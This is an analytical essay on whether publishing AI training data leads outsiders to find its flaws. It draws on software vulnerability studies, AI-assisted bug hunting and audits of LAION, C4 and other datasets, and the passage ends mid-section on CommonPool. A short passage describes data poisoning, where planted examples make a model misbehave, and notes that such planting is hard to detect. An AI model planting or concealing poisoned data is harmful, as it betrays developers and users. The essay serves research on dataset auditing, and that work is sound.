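# Does public release of training data lead outsiders to find its problems?

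## What does the claim that open data gets checked actually say?

Training data is the text, images or other examples from which an AI model learns. During training, a program makes small adjustments to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it better predicts parts of these examples, such as the next word of a sentence or the caption of a picture. Large language models learn from trillions of words.

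Language models train on trillions of words, most of which developers take from the web. They usually start with Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of billions of web pages. They download part of the archive, strip out menus and code, discard pages that look like spam and remove duplicates. Developers build image datasets in a similar way. LAION, a German non-profit, searched Common Crawl for pictures with alt-text, the short description that a website attaches to an image for readers who cannot see it. It then used a model called CLIP to score how well each description fitted its picture, and dropped pairs that scored below a cutoff. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) reports a cutoff of 0.3 for LAION-400M, which has 400 million pairs, and a looser 0.28 for LAION-2B-en, which has two billion. Software makes nearly all of these decisions, so the people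 who build such a dataset have seen almost none of it. This is one reason to hope that outsiders (anyone who neither built the dataset nor works for those who did) will examine it.

### Forms of release

"Open data" can mean different things. In the fullest form, developers publish the files themselves, and an outsider can download the same text that the model learned from. A URL-list dataset, such as LAION's, contains only web addresses and captions, and each user fetches the pictures. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of openness in language models, calls this a weaker form of release because the content behind an address can change or vanish. An auditor who downloads the pictures three years after the developers did is examining a different collection, with some pictures missing and possibly some new ones.

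A search interface reveals even less, only whether the dataset contains a passage that the outsider types in. Data Portraits, a tool mentioned in *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), supports this kind of check. It suits people who already know what they are looking for, such as an exam writer who suspects that the questions have leaked, but it is of little use for finding something unexpected. The least detailed form of release is a written summary of sources, sizes and filtering methods, which the European Union's AI Act requires from developers of general-purpose models. Islam and Zaman point out that naming Common Crawl as a source doesn't show which pages the developers selected or what they did to them. A summary can therefore reveal a doubtful source, but it is unlikely to reveal individual doubtful pages.

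Islam and Zaman scored the documentation of 41 language-model releases, in a search that closed in August 2026. Fourteen met their criterion for data replicability, which is roughly whether an outsider could reconstruct the data. The other 27 had published their weights, but only one of them named its main public datasets in enough detail. The share that met the criterion, about a third, overstates how common such data is among language models generally, because the sample leaves out models with closed weights, such as GPT and Claude, and favours developers who write technical reports. The clean split between the two groups is also partly a result of the method, since Islam and Zaman used data availability to sort the models into those groups.

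Downloads have shifted away from models with available training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that these models accounted for 79.3% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in 2022 and 39% in 2025. Because these are shares of downloads, a few popular models can strongly affect them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) found that training data was among the subjects large companies disclosed least about, in a year when the average transparency score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100.

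### What can be wrong with the data

Six kinds of problem come up again and again.

- Illegal material, above all child sexual abuse material (CSAM). An image model that has learned from it can produce more, and anyone who downloads the dataset may be breaking the law.
- Private information. Models memorise some of their examples, and researchers have recovered personal details from what models write.
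- Hateful or biased content. A model reproduces the associations in its data: Birhane and colleagues cite a test of GPT-3 in which 66 of 100 completions of prompts with the word "Muslim" were violent.
- Mislabelled examples, such as text filed under the wrong language. The model learns the wrong association, and its developers believe that it covers a language which it barely does.
- Contamination, where the data includes the questions or answers of a test that the model will later sit. Its score then partly measures memory.
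- Poisoning, where somebody plants examples so that the model misbehaves in a way the planter chose. A few documents can be enough, as Zingg and colleagues note in their survey of the attacks.

### Who makes the claim

In its strongest form, the claim is that if developers release a model's training data, outsiders will find serious problems in the data, find them sooner than if the data had stayed closed, and so get them fixed.

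Hardly anyone writes outright that open data gets checked. Birhane and colleagues, who audit datasets, call open access "a crucial prerequisite for independent audit and evaluation". *Instella* (2025), which introduces a small language model released with its data recipes, says that undisclosed data "makes data contamination difficult to audit". According to *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), outside researchers "cannot verify safety claims" without training data and details of later training. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) warns that people who have only a model's weights may be unable to audit it fully.

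All four claims imply that outsiders need access to check the data, but it doesn't follow that access leads to checking. Birhane and colleagues seem well aware of this, since they next call for continual audits of the datasets that are already open. The stronger claim, that access does lead to checking, usually comes from an analogy with open-source software and Linus's law, the maxim that with enough people looking at code, every bug is easy for someone to find.

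Zingg and colleagues think the analogy fails. Programmers write code for other people to read, whereas a training set is too large for anyone to inspect in depth, by hand or with current tools. Zingg and colleagues also argue that an outsider who finds no problems in a published dataset still cannot confirm that the model learned from that dataset alone. A user can rebuild a program from its published source and compare the result with the released version bit by bit, but training a large model twice on the same data generally gives different weights, and few could afford the second run anyway. Some published data is also the output of another model whose own training data is closed.

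This objection weakens the evidence from an audit that finds no problems, which is a serious loss for someone deciding whether to rely on a model. It does not weaken an outsider's finding that the published data contains something bad. A phone number in a published file, for example, is there whatever the model's weights contain.

### The open-source definition

The claim got something of a public test when the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the definition of open-source software, had to decide whether a developer must release training data before calling an AI system open source. The OSI's answer was a qualified no, set out in version 1.0 of its AI definition, which its board approved in October 2024.

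The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to common questions, sorts data into four classes. Developers must share any data they can legally reshare. For data that is public on the web, or that anyone can obtain or buy, they must say exactly where to get it. For data they cannot share, such as patient records, a detailed description is enough. OSI calls this documentation "data information". When volunteers tried out the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not.

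In Tech Brew's *A new definition of open source AI could clarify an industry debate* (2024), Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla said the data requirement was the most "hotly debated" part of the draft. She asked how developers could distribute data they don't have the rights to. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has since given its own examples in *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025). Patients may agree to let a hospital train a model on their scans but not publish them. European copyright law allows developers to train on protected works without giving them permission to redistribute those works. OSI argues that requiring the release of all training data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

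Barker (2024) replied that a definition that doesn't require the full data fails at its stated aim of identifying systems that people are free to use, study, modify and share. On OSI's discussion forum, a contributor to *Training data access* compared a system released without its full data to a program shipped as machine code without its source. Another, in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, doubted that anyone could recreate an equivalent system from a description of the data, and wanted to see an organisation do it.

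Most of this dispute is about whether programmers need the data to modify the system. Finding flaws comes up as a side benefit. OSI lists checks for bias and data poisoning among the reasons people who build on a model need transparency, but even a detailed description of the data cannot support a check for poisoning, because whoever writes it does not know that the poisoned page is there. For data that cannot lawfully be shared, the definition accepts a description instead, which may well be right but leaves outsiders unable to inspect the data.

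Two years on, the definition is unchanged and still debated. All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1*, a notice for a 2025 conference session, mentioned recommendations to OSI's board for an updated version. On October 21, 2026, OSI held a meeting in Raleigh, North Carolina, to examine the definition's impact, according to the invitation, OSI's *Open Source AI Salon*. OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) describes the meeting as the first in a series. When OSI posted *ATO 2026* (2026) on December 1, its website still listed version 1.0. Without waiting for a revision, Zingg and colleagues call the looser usage of "open data" insufficient, and count data as open only if developers publish a large part of it or point to it precisely enough for others to rebuild most of it.

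### Four steps

Suppose that a released dataset does contain a serious problem. Someone has to look at the part of the data where it sits. That person has to recognise it. They have to report it to somebody in a position to do something, and that somebody has to act, by correcting the dataset, withdrawing it or warning its users. If any step fails, the problem stays. The chance that release leads to a repair is therefore a product, in which each factor assumes that the steps before it have succeeded:

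P(repair) = P(look) × P(recognise) × P(report) × P(act)

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the four steps have chances of success of 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7. Each step is more likely than not to succeed, but the chance that all four do is the product, about 0.24. More readers would raise only the first two chances, those of looking and recognising. Even if both became certain, the overall chance would be 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56.

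The real values must differ greatly between kinds of problem. A leaked exam question is easy to recognize, because the people who wrote the exam can search for its exact wording. The chance of recognizing a well-hidden poisoned document may be close to zero, and then it hardly matters how many people look. CSAM is hard even to look for, because possessing it is a crime in most countries and an outsider therefore cannot simply download the images and look through them. Acting on a discovery is also difficult, because correcting the dataset does nothing to a model that has already learned from it. Zingg and colleagues conclude that only retraining from scratch reliably removes a flaw.

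### Possible and likely

Whether release makes discovery possible and whether it makes discovery likely are separate questions that are often confused. Zingg and colleagues separate them explicitly, and in comparing models with software they discuss only what users can do, not what users are likely to do. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) draws a related distinction between an audit and auditability, which is a system's capacity to be audited.

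A single successful audit is strong evidence that releasing data makes it possible for outsiders to check it. Birhane and colleagues ran a hate-speech detector over captions from two LAION datasets, which they could do because anyone can download the captions. No outsider could have done the same with the closed image collections that Google and OpenAI had built. Even with open data, limited computing resources restricted the team to a sample of 16 million captions out of some 2.4 billion. A stricter test would be to plant known flaws in a dataset and count how many the auditors find.

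A list of famous discoveries can't show how likely outsiders are to find problems in released data, because it leaves out the problems nobody found. A better study would take all released datasets above some size and measure how many of them anyone has audited, for which problems, and with what discovery lag, the time between the data's public appearance and the first documented finding.

*When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) labelled the topics of 662 discussion threads about models on Hugging Face. Four labels concerned bias or moderation, and 137 concerned access and licensing. This fits the suspicion that most people who download a model want to get it running and are not inspecting anything. But the evidence is weak, because the threads are about models rather than datasets, and the study excluded models whose forums had filled with political argument, where complaints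 about bias would have been most common.

Release could improve training data even if outsiders never find a problem, because a developer who expects inspection may clean the data more carefully beforehand. Zingg and colleagues doubt that this works where the chance of detection is low. That seems right, and it means that deterrence also depends on how likely outsiders are to find problems. Zingg and colleagues do accept that legal exposure may make open developers choosier about what they train on.

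That possibility complicates the most important comparison, between open and closed data. If outsiders report more problems in open datasets, that may be because those datasets are easier to search, not because they are worse. If they report fewer, the developers may have cleaned the data before releasing it. Closed data also gets some outside scrutiny, since researchers have extracted training examples from closed models just by querying them. In the cleanest test, researchers would draw two datasets from the same part of Common Crawl, publish one, keep the other closed, and follow both for several years. Someone would then have to open the closed dataset and count the problems outsiders had missed.

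## What does open-source software show about outsiders finding flaws?

Nobody has yet counted how many of the large released datasets anyone has checked. Researchers can come much closer to such a count for software. Programmers have published source code for decades, and since 1999 a public catalogue has numbered each security flaw reported to it. Many entries credit the finder, and an open-source project's records show roughly when the flaw entered the code.

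### Linus's law

The programmer Eric Raymond set out Linus's law in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay about how Linus Torvalds and a large group of volunteers built Linux. He put it briefly as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". More formally, he wrote that with "a large enough beta-tester and co-developer base", somebody will quickly pin down almost any problem, and the fix will be "obvious to someone". A beta-tester is a user who tries a program before its final release.

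The short version suggests people reading code, but the formal version is at least as much about people running the program and reporting what breaks. A post on Microsoft's security blog, written while the company was testing Windows Vista, makes this point and adds that nothing in the formal version applies only to open-source software. The blogger imagines an open project with five core developers and about 20 users who help with the code, and a closed product with 50 developers and 50 testers, each with 500 active users. It is hard to see how the open project would fix more bugs simply because it is open, though Microsoft had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

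Both versions of the maxim require enough people to be looking at the code, but neither gives a reason to think that publishing it will attract them. In the words of the same post, the ability to inspect code "does not confirm that it actually gets inspected".

The usual example is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that a large share of websites use to encrypt their traffic. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim it was much longer, and receive in reply whatever lay next to the message in the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The faulty code was public for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?* (2021), by Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues, quotes Jim Zemlin, who ran the Linux Foundation, as saying, "In these cases the eyeballs weren't really looking."

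### Who reports flaws

Heartbleed is famous for its severity, so it may not be typical. Alexopoulos and colleagues studied a broader set of vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker can exploit, in four large projects: the Mozilla programs (chiefly the Firefox browser), the Apache web server, the programming language PHP and the Linux kernel. They searched security notices and bug trackers for the names of those credited with each discovery. Of 5,648 vulnerabilities catalogued up to January 2021, they could name a reporter for 4,756. These came from 2,193 reporters, nearly all individuals and the rest teams or organisations.

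Across four of the most widely used pieces of software in the world, about 20% of the reporters, or roughly 440 people and teams, accounted for about 80% of the reports over some two decades. Reports were less concentrated in Apache, where 41% of reporters supplied 59% of reports, than in Mozilla, where 22% supplied 78%. In Linux and Mozilla, about half of the people who reported something in a given year had never done so before. Alexopoulos and colleagues conclude that projects depend both on a dedicated core and on the "many eyeballs" of people who report once or twice.

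Most reporters were outsiders. Mozilla's own staff were involved in about a third of its vulnerability reports, and insiders were involved in under 10% in the other three projects. Outsiders and insiders are hard to separate, though, because 35% of individual reporters had also contributed code to at least one of the four projects. Many of the outsiders were professionals. About half of all reports came from people who gave an affiliation, and Google, Tencent, Qihoo 360 and Red Hat were among the largest contributors. Confirmed bounties, the cash rewards that some projects pay for reports, covered only 27% of Mozilla's vulnerabilities, 22% of PHP's, 6% of Apache's and almost none of Linux's. Counting every report by anyone who ever received a bounty raises Mozilla's share to 55% but Linux's only to 2%.

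Only 83 of the reporters had reported a vulnerability in more than one of the four projects, and many of the most productive specialised in one type of flaw. This suggests that finding vulnerabilities takes knowledge that a casual reader of the code doesn't have. It also fits Alexopoulos and colleagues' argument that a program's popularity is a poor measure of how many people are checking it. Millions of people, for example, use a browser without ever running into a vulnerability.

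The study is a limited test of Raymond's maxim because its catalogue omits people who read the code and found nothing. Nobody can work out from it how many readers each discovery took. The four projects are also among the most closely watched anywhere. A small library maintained by one volunteer probably has far fewer people reporting flaws, and may have none.

Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams, whose work Alexopoulos and colleagues summarise, found that Linux files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times more likely to have a vulnerability. This is compatible with the maxim, which is about how quickly people find mistakes, not how many they introduce. These developers were changing the files, and each change could introduce a mistake. Files that many developers change are probably also larger and more complicated than average. Besides, Meneely and Williams could count only the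 vulnerabilities that somebody had discovered. If more people examine a file, they should discover more of its flaws, so a high count is partly what Raymond would predict. A fair test would require knowing how many flaws each file still contains, which nobody knows.

### How long flaws last

If bugs are easier to find when many people can read the code, vulnerabilities in well-known open-source programs should not last long. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) measured the time between the change that introduced a vulnerability and the change that fixed it. This lifetime is a little longer than the time taken to find the vulnerability, because it includes the time developers took to write the fix.

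Open-source projects keep a dated record of every change, and developers often cite a vulnerability's catalogue number when they fix it, so the date of the fix is fairly easy to find. The date the vulnerability was introduced is much harder to find. To estimate it, the team took the lines that each fix altered, along with some neighbouring lines, looked up when each line had last been changed before the fix, and averaged the dates. A change counted for more if it accounted for more of the lines. For instance, if three lines dated from 2010 and one from 2014, the estimated origin would be 2011. The estimate for a single vulnerability can be years off, but the errors largely cancel out over a big sample. When the team tested the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities with known origins, the estimated average lifetime was 117 days too long.

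Researchers linked 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 projects to their fixes. The vulnerabilities lasted 1,501 days on average, or a little over four years. The average was about two years in Chromium, the browser code underneath Google Chrome, nearly eight in PHP and about seven in OpenSSL, where people noticed Heartbleed earlier than average.

The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, the same curve that describes radioactive decay. If τ is the mean lifetime, the share of vulnerabilities still in the code after t years is

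S(t) = e^(−t/τ)

With a mean of four years, the share that remains is 78% (e^(−0.25)) after one year, 37% (e^(−1)) after four years, and 8% (e^(−2.5)) after ten years. Half are gone after about 2.8 years.

On an exponential curve, a surviving vulnerability has the same chance of being removed every year, here about 22%. One that has already survived nine years in public is as likely to survive a tenth as a new one is to survive its first. This weakens the argument that old code can be trusted because so many people must have read it. The curve describes the whole sample and may not hold for every program. It also stops fitting well beyond about 5,000 days, partly because much of the code isn't that old.

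All of these figures leave out vulnerabilities that nobody has found, because a vulnerability enters the sample only when someone fixes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program starts with 200 vulnerabilities. Outsiders eventually find 100 of them, after four years on average, and never find the other 100. A researcher who could see only the first group would report that 8% remained after ten years, but 108 of the 200, or 54%, would actually remain. The four-year average is therefore better read as a minimum for vulnerabilities in general. It is also weak evidence about flaws that somebody hides on purpose, such as the xz backdoor of 2024.

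Across the whole sample, the average age of vulnerabilities when developers fixed them rose by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought it more likely that developers were still adding vulnerabilities about as fast as they removed them than that they were adding fewer and working through an old stock, which should have changed the shape of the curve but didn't. They also saw encouraging signs that people were removing vulnerable code faster than ordinary turnover would, since it was younger on average than the rest of the code, and in Chromium the difference was growing.

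Better tools made less difference than the team expected. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs until it crashes, became common in open-source projects around 2016. It is especially good at exposing errors in how a program handles memory. If fuzzing had cleared out the old errors, the average age of the memory flaws fixed in Linux should have jumped and then dropped, but it did neither. One explanation is that fuzzers keep reaching code they had not properly tested before. Another is that developers fix many of the bugs that fuzzing exposes before they release the code, so those bugs never get a catalogue number. Linux developers had fixed more than 3,000 bugs exposed by a single fuzzer, syzkaller.

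Security flaws also last for years outside these 11 projects. Li and Paxson, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), covered 682 projects and found that a third of the security flaws had entered the code more than three years before the fix. Their method deliberately underestimates how long flaws last, so the real share is probably higher.

Even after a flaw is fixed, users may not hear about it for a long time. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) collected 20,951 vulnerabilities that had left some trace on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, before the public catalogue listed them. In 15.4% of these cases, the trace was at least a year older than the listing. In 94 of the slow cases studied by hand, the median time to a patch was nine days, but the median time to public disclosure was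 619 days. Common reasons for the delay were that nobody had reported the flaw to the catalogue, that developers had misjudged how serious it was, or that nobody was actively maintaining the project. In many of these cases, an outsider or developer had found something, and the delay came in recognising what it was and passing it on.

### Searching with AI

Until recently, few people had the skill and patience to find subtle vulnerabilities, which limited how many were found. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it initially gave only to selected companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe putting a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asking the model, in a short paragraph, to find a security vulnerability.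 The model ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain one. Separate copies of the model then each read one file, ran the program to test for possible vulnerabilities, and wrote up what they found, with a demonstration. A final copy checked whether each reported vulnerability was real and important enough to pursue.

One result was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In 1998 its developers added a feature that lets a computer tell a sender which parts of a transmission have arrived. The code checked the end of the range that the other computer reported but not the start. An attacker could supply a start value so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed, and OpenBSD would then treat the same number as both below one limit and above another. It would try to write to an address that didn't exist and crash the machine. The thousand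 runs that turned up this bug and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000 in total.

Another result was a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a library that much of the internet uses to process video. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and uses the number 65,535 as a marker for "no slice here". Ordinary videos have only a few slices per frame, but an attacker can build a frame with so many that one of them is numbered 65,535. FFmpeg then writes data outside the memory set aside for it. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 made it exploitable. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the vulnerability critical, but researchers had fuzzed FFmpeg for years without finding it. FFmpeg was also among the 11 projects in the study of lifetimes, but its three-year average there could not include this vulnerability, because nobody knew about it.

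These cases support the claim that publishing code allows outsiders to find its flaws. Anthropic is an outsider to both projects, and it could search their code because the developers had published it. But the code had been public for 27 years in one case and 16 in the other, so access alone had not been enough to expose the flaws.

Anthropic later searched open-source software for flaws on a large scale, and its figures show what happens to discoveries once flaws become easy to find. The May column below comes from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, and the November column comes from Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard.

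| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by security specialists | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers are the people, often volunteers, who look after an open-source project. Anthropic sent them some reports without an outside review, often at their request, so the reported findings are not a subset of the confirmed ones. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reported findings had skipped outside review. Maintainers had by then patched about 12% of the findings they had received, up from 6% in May. Under 2% of all the candidates had led to a patch.

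Anthropic searched more than 1,000 projects, according to its May report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Help Net Security gives the number as 281, but that was the number of projects that had received at least one vulnerability report. This explanation comes from dashboard text that Coopersmith (2026) copied to a security mailing list the day after Anthropic's report, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November, 680 projects had received at least one vulnerability report.

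In May Anthropic gave three reasons why so few candidates had led to a fix. Many reports were recent, and maintainers normally get 90 days before the details become public. Its count had probably missed some patches. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some had asked the company to slow down. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), found "something fishy" in the figures and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. The 90-day explanation has weakened since May, but the shortage of people remains. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) still describes human checking as the bottleneck.

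The harshest critic has been VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that only 217 of the findings had been fixed. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared that figure with Anthropic's 629 and found both accurate. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 are all reported vulnerabilities for which maintainers have since released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is the relevant one for judging whether discovery leads to repair.

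VulnCheck's point about quality is better supported. Reviewers confirmed 94% of the findings they examined, but that rate includes duplicates of known bugs and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Reviewers also examined only a sixth of the candidates, and Help Net Security reports a warning that these were probably not a random selection. Some of the dashboard's totals fell in November because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates of others.

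Maintainers have been less impressed than reviewers. VulnCheck writes that the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic by November. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. Cornelißen adds that since late October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because so many were arriving from all sides. The model also tends to overrate the severity of what it finds. Of eight vulnerabilities that it rated critical and that later received catalogue numbers, only one kept the rating. How dangerous a flaw is depends on how people set up and use the program, and Help Net Security points out that this is hard to tell from source code.

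Insiders moved much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using a less capable Anthropic model patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in about three weeks, and Anthropic attributes the speed largely to their repairing their own code. Firefox is open-source and much of the companies' code presumably isn't, so whether the code was public doesn't seem to have made the difference. In both cases, the people who found the flaws could also fix them. In 2026, finding a vulnerability no longer seems harder than understanding it, though Torvalds once told Raymond that finding a problem was "the bigger challenge."

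Developers can still repair a flaw quickly when it is serious enough. On October 21, 2026, PHP's developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws that researchers had reported after AI-assisted audits. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, put the share of websites at risk at 70%, and Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, ranked the discovery among AI's most consequential in security. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, one of the bugs was two years old and had stumped human developers until researchers using AI turned it into a working attack in two weeks. People had seen the problem but had not recognised what an attacker could do with it.

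The disclosure went less smoothly. Krazit (2026) wrote in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the security community had "stumbled across the finish line". Publicity helps attackers as well as users, even when a flaw is fixed quietly. Li and Paxson found that attackers who watch a project's public code can often see a fix weeks or months before users hear about it.

### From code to data

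Much of this should apply to released training data. A popular program hasn't necessarily been examined closely, and the same is probably true of a dataset that thousands of people have downloaded. If a few hundred people and teams did most of the work on four of the best-known software projects, the number who regularly audit datasets is probably very small. Delays of several years would be normal. If AI makes datasets easy to search, it could produce a long list of suspected problems that nobody has time to check.

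In other ways data is harder to check. Many software flaws cause a crash, which is easy to verify. Carlini and colleagues relied on AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a program touches memory it shouldn't. When they used it with an earlier model to search Firefox, all 112 of the bugs they reported were real. Data has no equivalent of a crash. A bad example has an effect only after a developer has trained a model on it, together with billions of others, and even then it is hard to trace the model's behaviour back to that example. There is a firm test for leaked exam questions, but most problems in data need someone's judgement.

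That judgement is difficult because people disagree about what counts as a flaw. Even in software, where the basic idea is fairly clear (a flaw lets an attacker do something the program should prevent), curl's developers and Anthropic disagreed about most of the reports that curl had assessed. With data, the answer often depends on what the data is for. An insulting caption is a defect in a dataset for teaching a model to describe pictures, but a dataset for training a hate-speech detector needs insults. A phone number might come from a leaked customer file or a plumber's advertisement. Child abuse images are the clear exception, since the law defines them.

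Software also has a public catalogue of known flaws. As Li and Paxson explain, a researcher or company that identifies a vulnerability asks an authorised body for a number, known as a CVE identifier. Once the details are public, analysts at a US government database add a description, the affected versions and a severity score. Anyone who uses the program can then look up its known flaws, and two people who find the same flaw can tell it is the same one. Datasets have no standard system like this. An auditor may describe a problem in a paper or blog post, and a company that trained its model on a filtered, copied or extended version of the dataset may never come across it. The lack of a catalogue also makes it much harder to do for data what Alexopoulos and colleagues did for code. One part would be easier, though, because many datasets are released all at once on a known date, so researchers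 would not have to reconstruct when a problem first became public.

Software flaws and training data flaws differ most in how they are fixed once found. A software patch often changes only a few lines, and installing it usually removes the flaw, although Li and Paxson found that 7% of security patches did not fully work. A website could deal with Heartbleed by installing a corrected version of OpenSSL and replacing any keys and passwords that might have leaked. A model that has already learned from a bad example can't be patched this way, so its developer has to train it again.

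## What have outsiders found in released datasets, and how long did it take?

Outsiders have found many kinds of problems in released datasets, including child abuse images, private documents, hateful text, wrong labels and leaked test questions. They found these problems between a few weeks and about 12 years after release.

### Problems in plain view

The longest delays were with early image datasets, even though finding the problem took little more than reading a list of labels. MIT researchers built 80 Million Tiny Images, released in 2008, by taking tens of thousands of nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and downloading the pictures that search engines returned for each one. Some of the nouns were racist or sexist slurs, so the dataset had pictures of people labeled with them. Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported this in 2020. ImageNet, released in 2009, also took its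 categories from WordNet, and in 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen drew wide attention to its insulting categories for people. Most ImageNet users worked with a subset of 1,000 categories, hardly any of them about people, and had no particular reason to look at the rest.

A specialist can be much quicker. In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health released ChestX-ray14, a dataset of more than 100,000 chest X-rays with labels that software had extracted from doctors' written reports. Within a few months the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner had examined the X-rays, which few computer scientists can read, and reported that many of the labels were wrong.

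In 2016 Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of about ten million photographs of supposed celebrities. Three years later, the artist and researcher Adam Harvey showed that it included journalists and activists who had never agreed to be in a face-recognition dataset. Google introduced C4, a large collection of web text, in 2019. Two years later, Jesse Dodge and colleagues reported that the list of banned words used to filter it had removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities, and that the remaining text contained questions from benchmark tests.

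How long it took outsiders to find the problem with Books3 depends on what counts as the discovery. This collection of nearly 200,000 books came out in 2020 and became part of The Pile, a popular text dataset. The Pile's documentation named a pirate library as the source of the books, but nobody had published a list of them. In 2023 the journalist Alex Reisner extracted the books' identifying numbers and reported which authors' work was included. The piracy was therefore public from the start, but the titles, which an author would want to know, took about three years to come out.

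### Hateful captions in LAION

Birhane and Prabhu later audited LAION's datasets. In 2021, about two months after the release of LAION-400M, they and Emmanuel Kahembwe reported pornography and crude stereotypes among its images. Problems in the captions took longer to find. LAION had built a filter for explicit images but had not checked the captions for hate speech.

Birhane and colleagues ran a sample of captions through pysentimiento, a program that gives a text three scores between 0 and 1, for how hateful it is, whether it targets a particular group, and how aggressive it is. They defined the Hate Content Rate as the percentage of captions that score above a chosen threshold *t*:

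HCR(*t*) = 100 × (captions scoring above *t*) ÷ (captions tested)

At a threshold of 0.5 on any of the three scores, 0.298% of captions failed in a sample of 3.2 million from LAION-400M, and 0.344% failed in a sample of 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. The samples are large enough that chance can't explain the gap. The often-quoted increase of 12% is cautious, because it compares the top of the likely range for the smaller dataset (0.304%) with the bottom of the range for the larger one (0.341%). The central estimates give an increase of about 15%. At the 0.344% rate, about eight million captions in all of LAION-2B-en would fail.

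The audit also shows that checking one dataset is no substitute for checking its successor. The same organisation built LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en from the same web archive, yet applying LAION-400M's failure rate to LAION-2B-en would have underestimated the number of failing captions by close to a million.

It is doubtful whether size itself caused the increase. Birhane and colleagues accept that LAION's looser caption cutoff for the larger dataset may partly explain it. They also suspect that the larger dataset drew more heavily on poor-quality parts of Common Crawl. Two datasets are also too few to establish a trend.

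The absolute rates depend heavily on the program, pysentimiento. If it wrongly flagged three harmless captions in every thousand, false alarms alone would produce a rate of about 0.3%. It scored one caption, a political slogan about government spending and illegal immigrants, as 0.90 hateful, but readers would disagree about whether it is hateful. The comparison between the datasets is more reliable because the same program scored both, though it would mislead if the larger dataset had more of the kinds of text that the program misclassifies.

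About 6% of the pictures that LAION's image filter marked as unsafe had captions that scored as hateful, compared with 0.24% of the pictures it passed. Removing the marked pictures therefore helps, but leaves violent sexual text attached to harmless-looking photographs.

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, tested whether models trained on the two datasets differed. They gave 597 standardised portraits of volunteers to two models of identical design, one trained on each dataset. For each portrait, the model chose the best of eight labels: "human being", four animal terms, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The model trained on LAION-400M chose "human being" for 18.6% of the faces, and the one trained on LAION-2B-en for 9.4%. The first model labelled 14% of Black men and 21% of Black women "criminal", and the second labelled 77% and 41%.

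Those numbers are alarming, but they compare only two models, and two training runs can differ for reasons unrelated to hateful captions. The test also forced a choice among eight labels, seven of which were insulting. The results are good evidence that both models had learned ugly associations, but much weaker evidence that an extra 0.05 percentage points of hateful captions was responsible for the difference between them.

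### Private documents in CommonPool

DataComp CommonPool is a URL-list dataset with 12.8 billion entries, released in April 2023. Its makers warned in the documentation that it very probably contained sensitive material. To limit the harm, they used a program called SCRFD to find faces and supplied a download script that blurs them unless the user turns blurring off.

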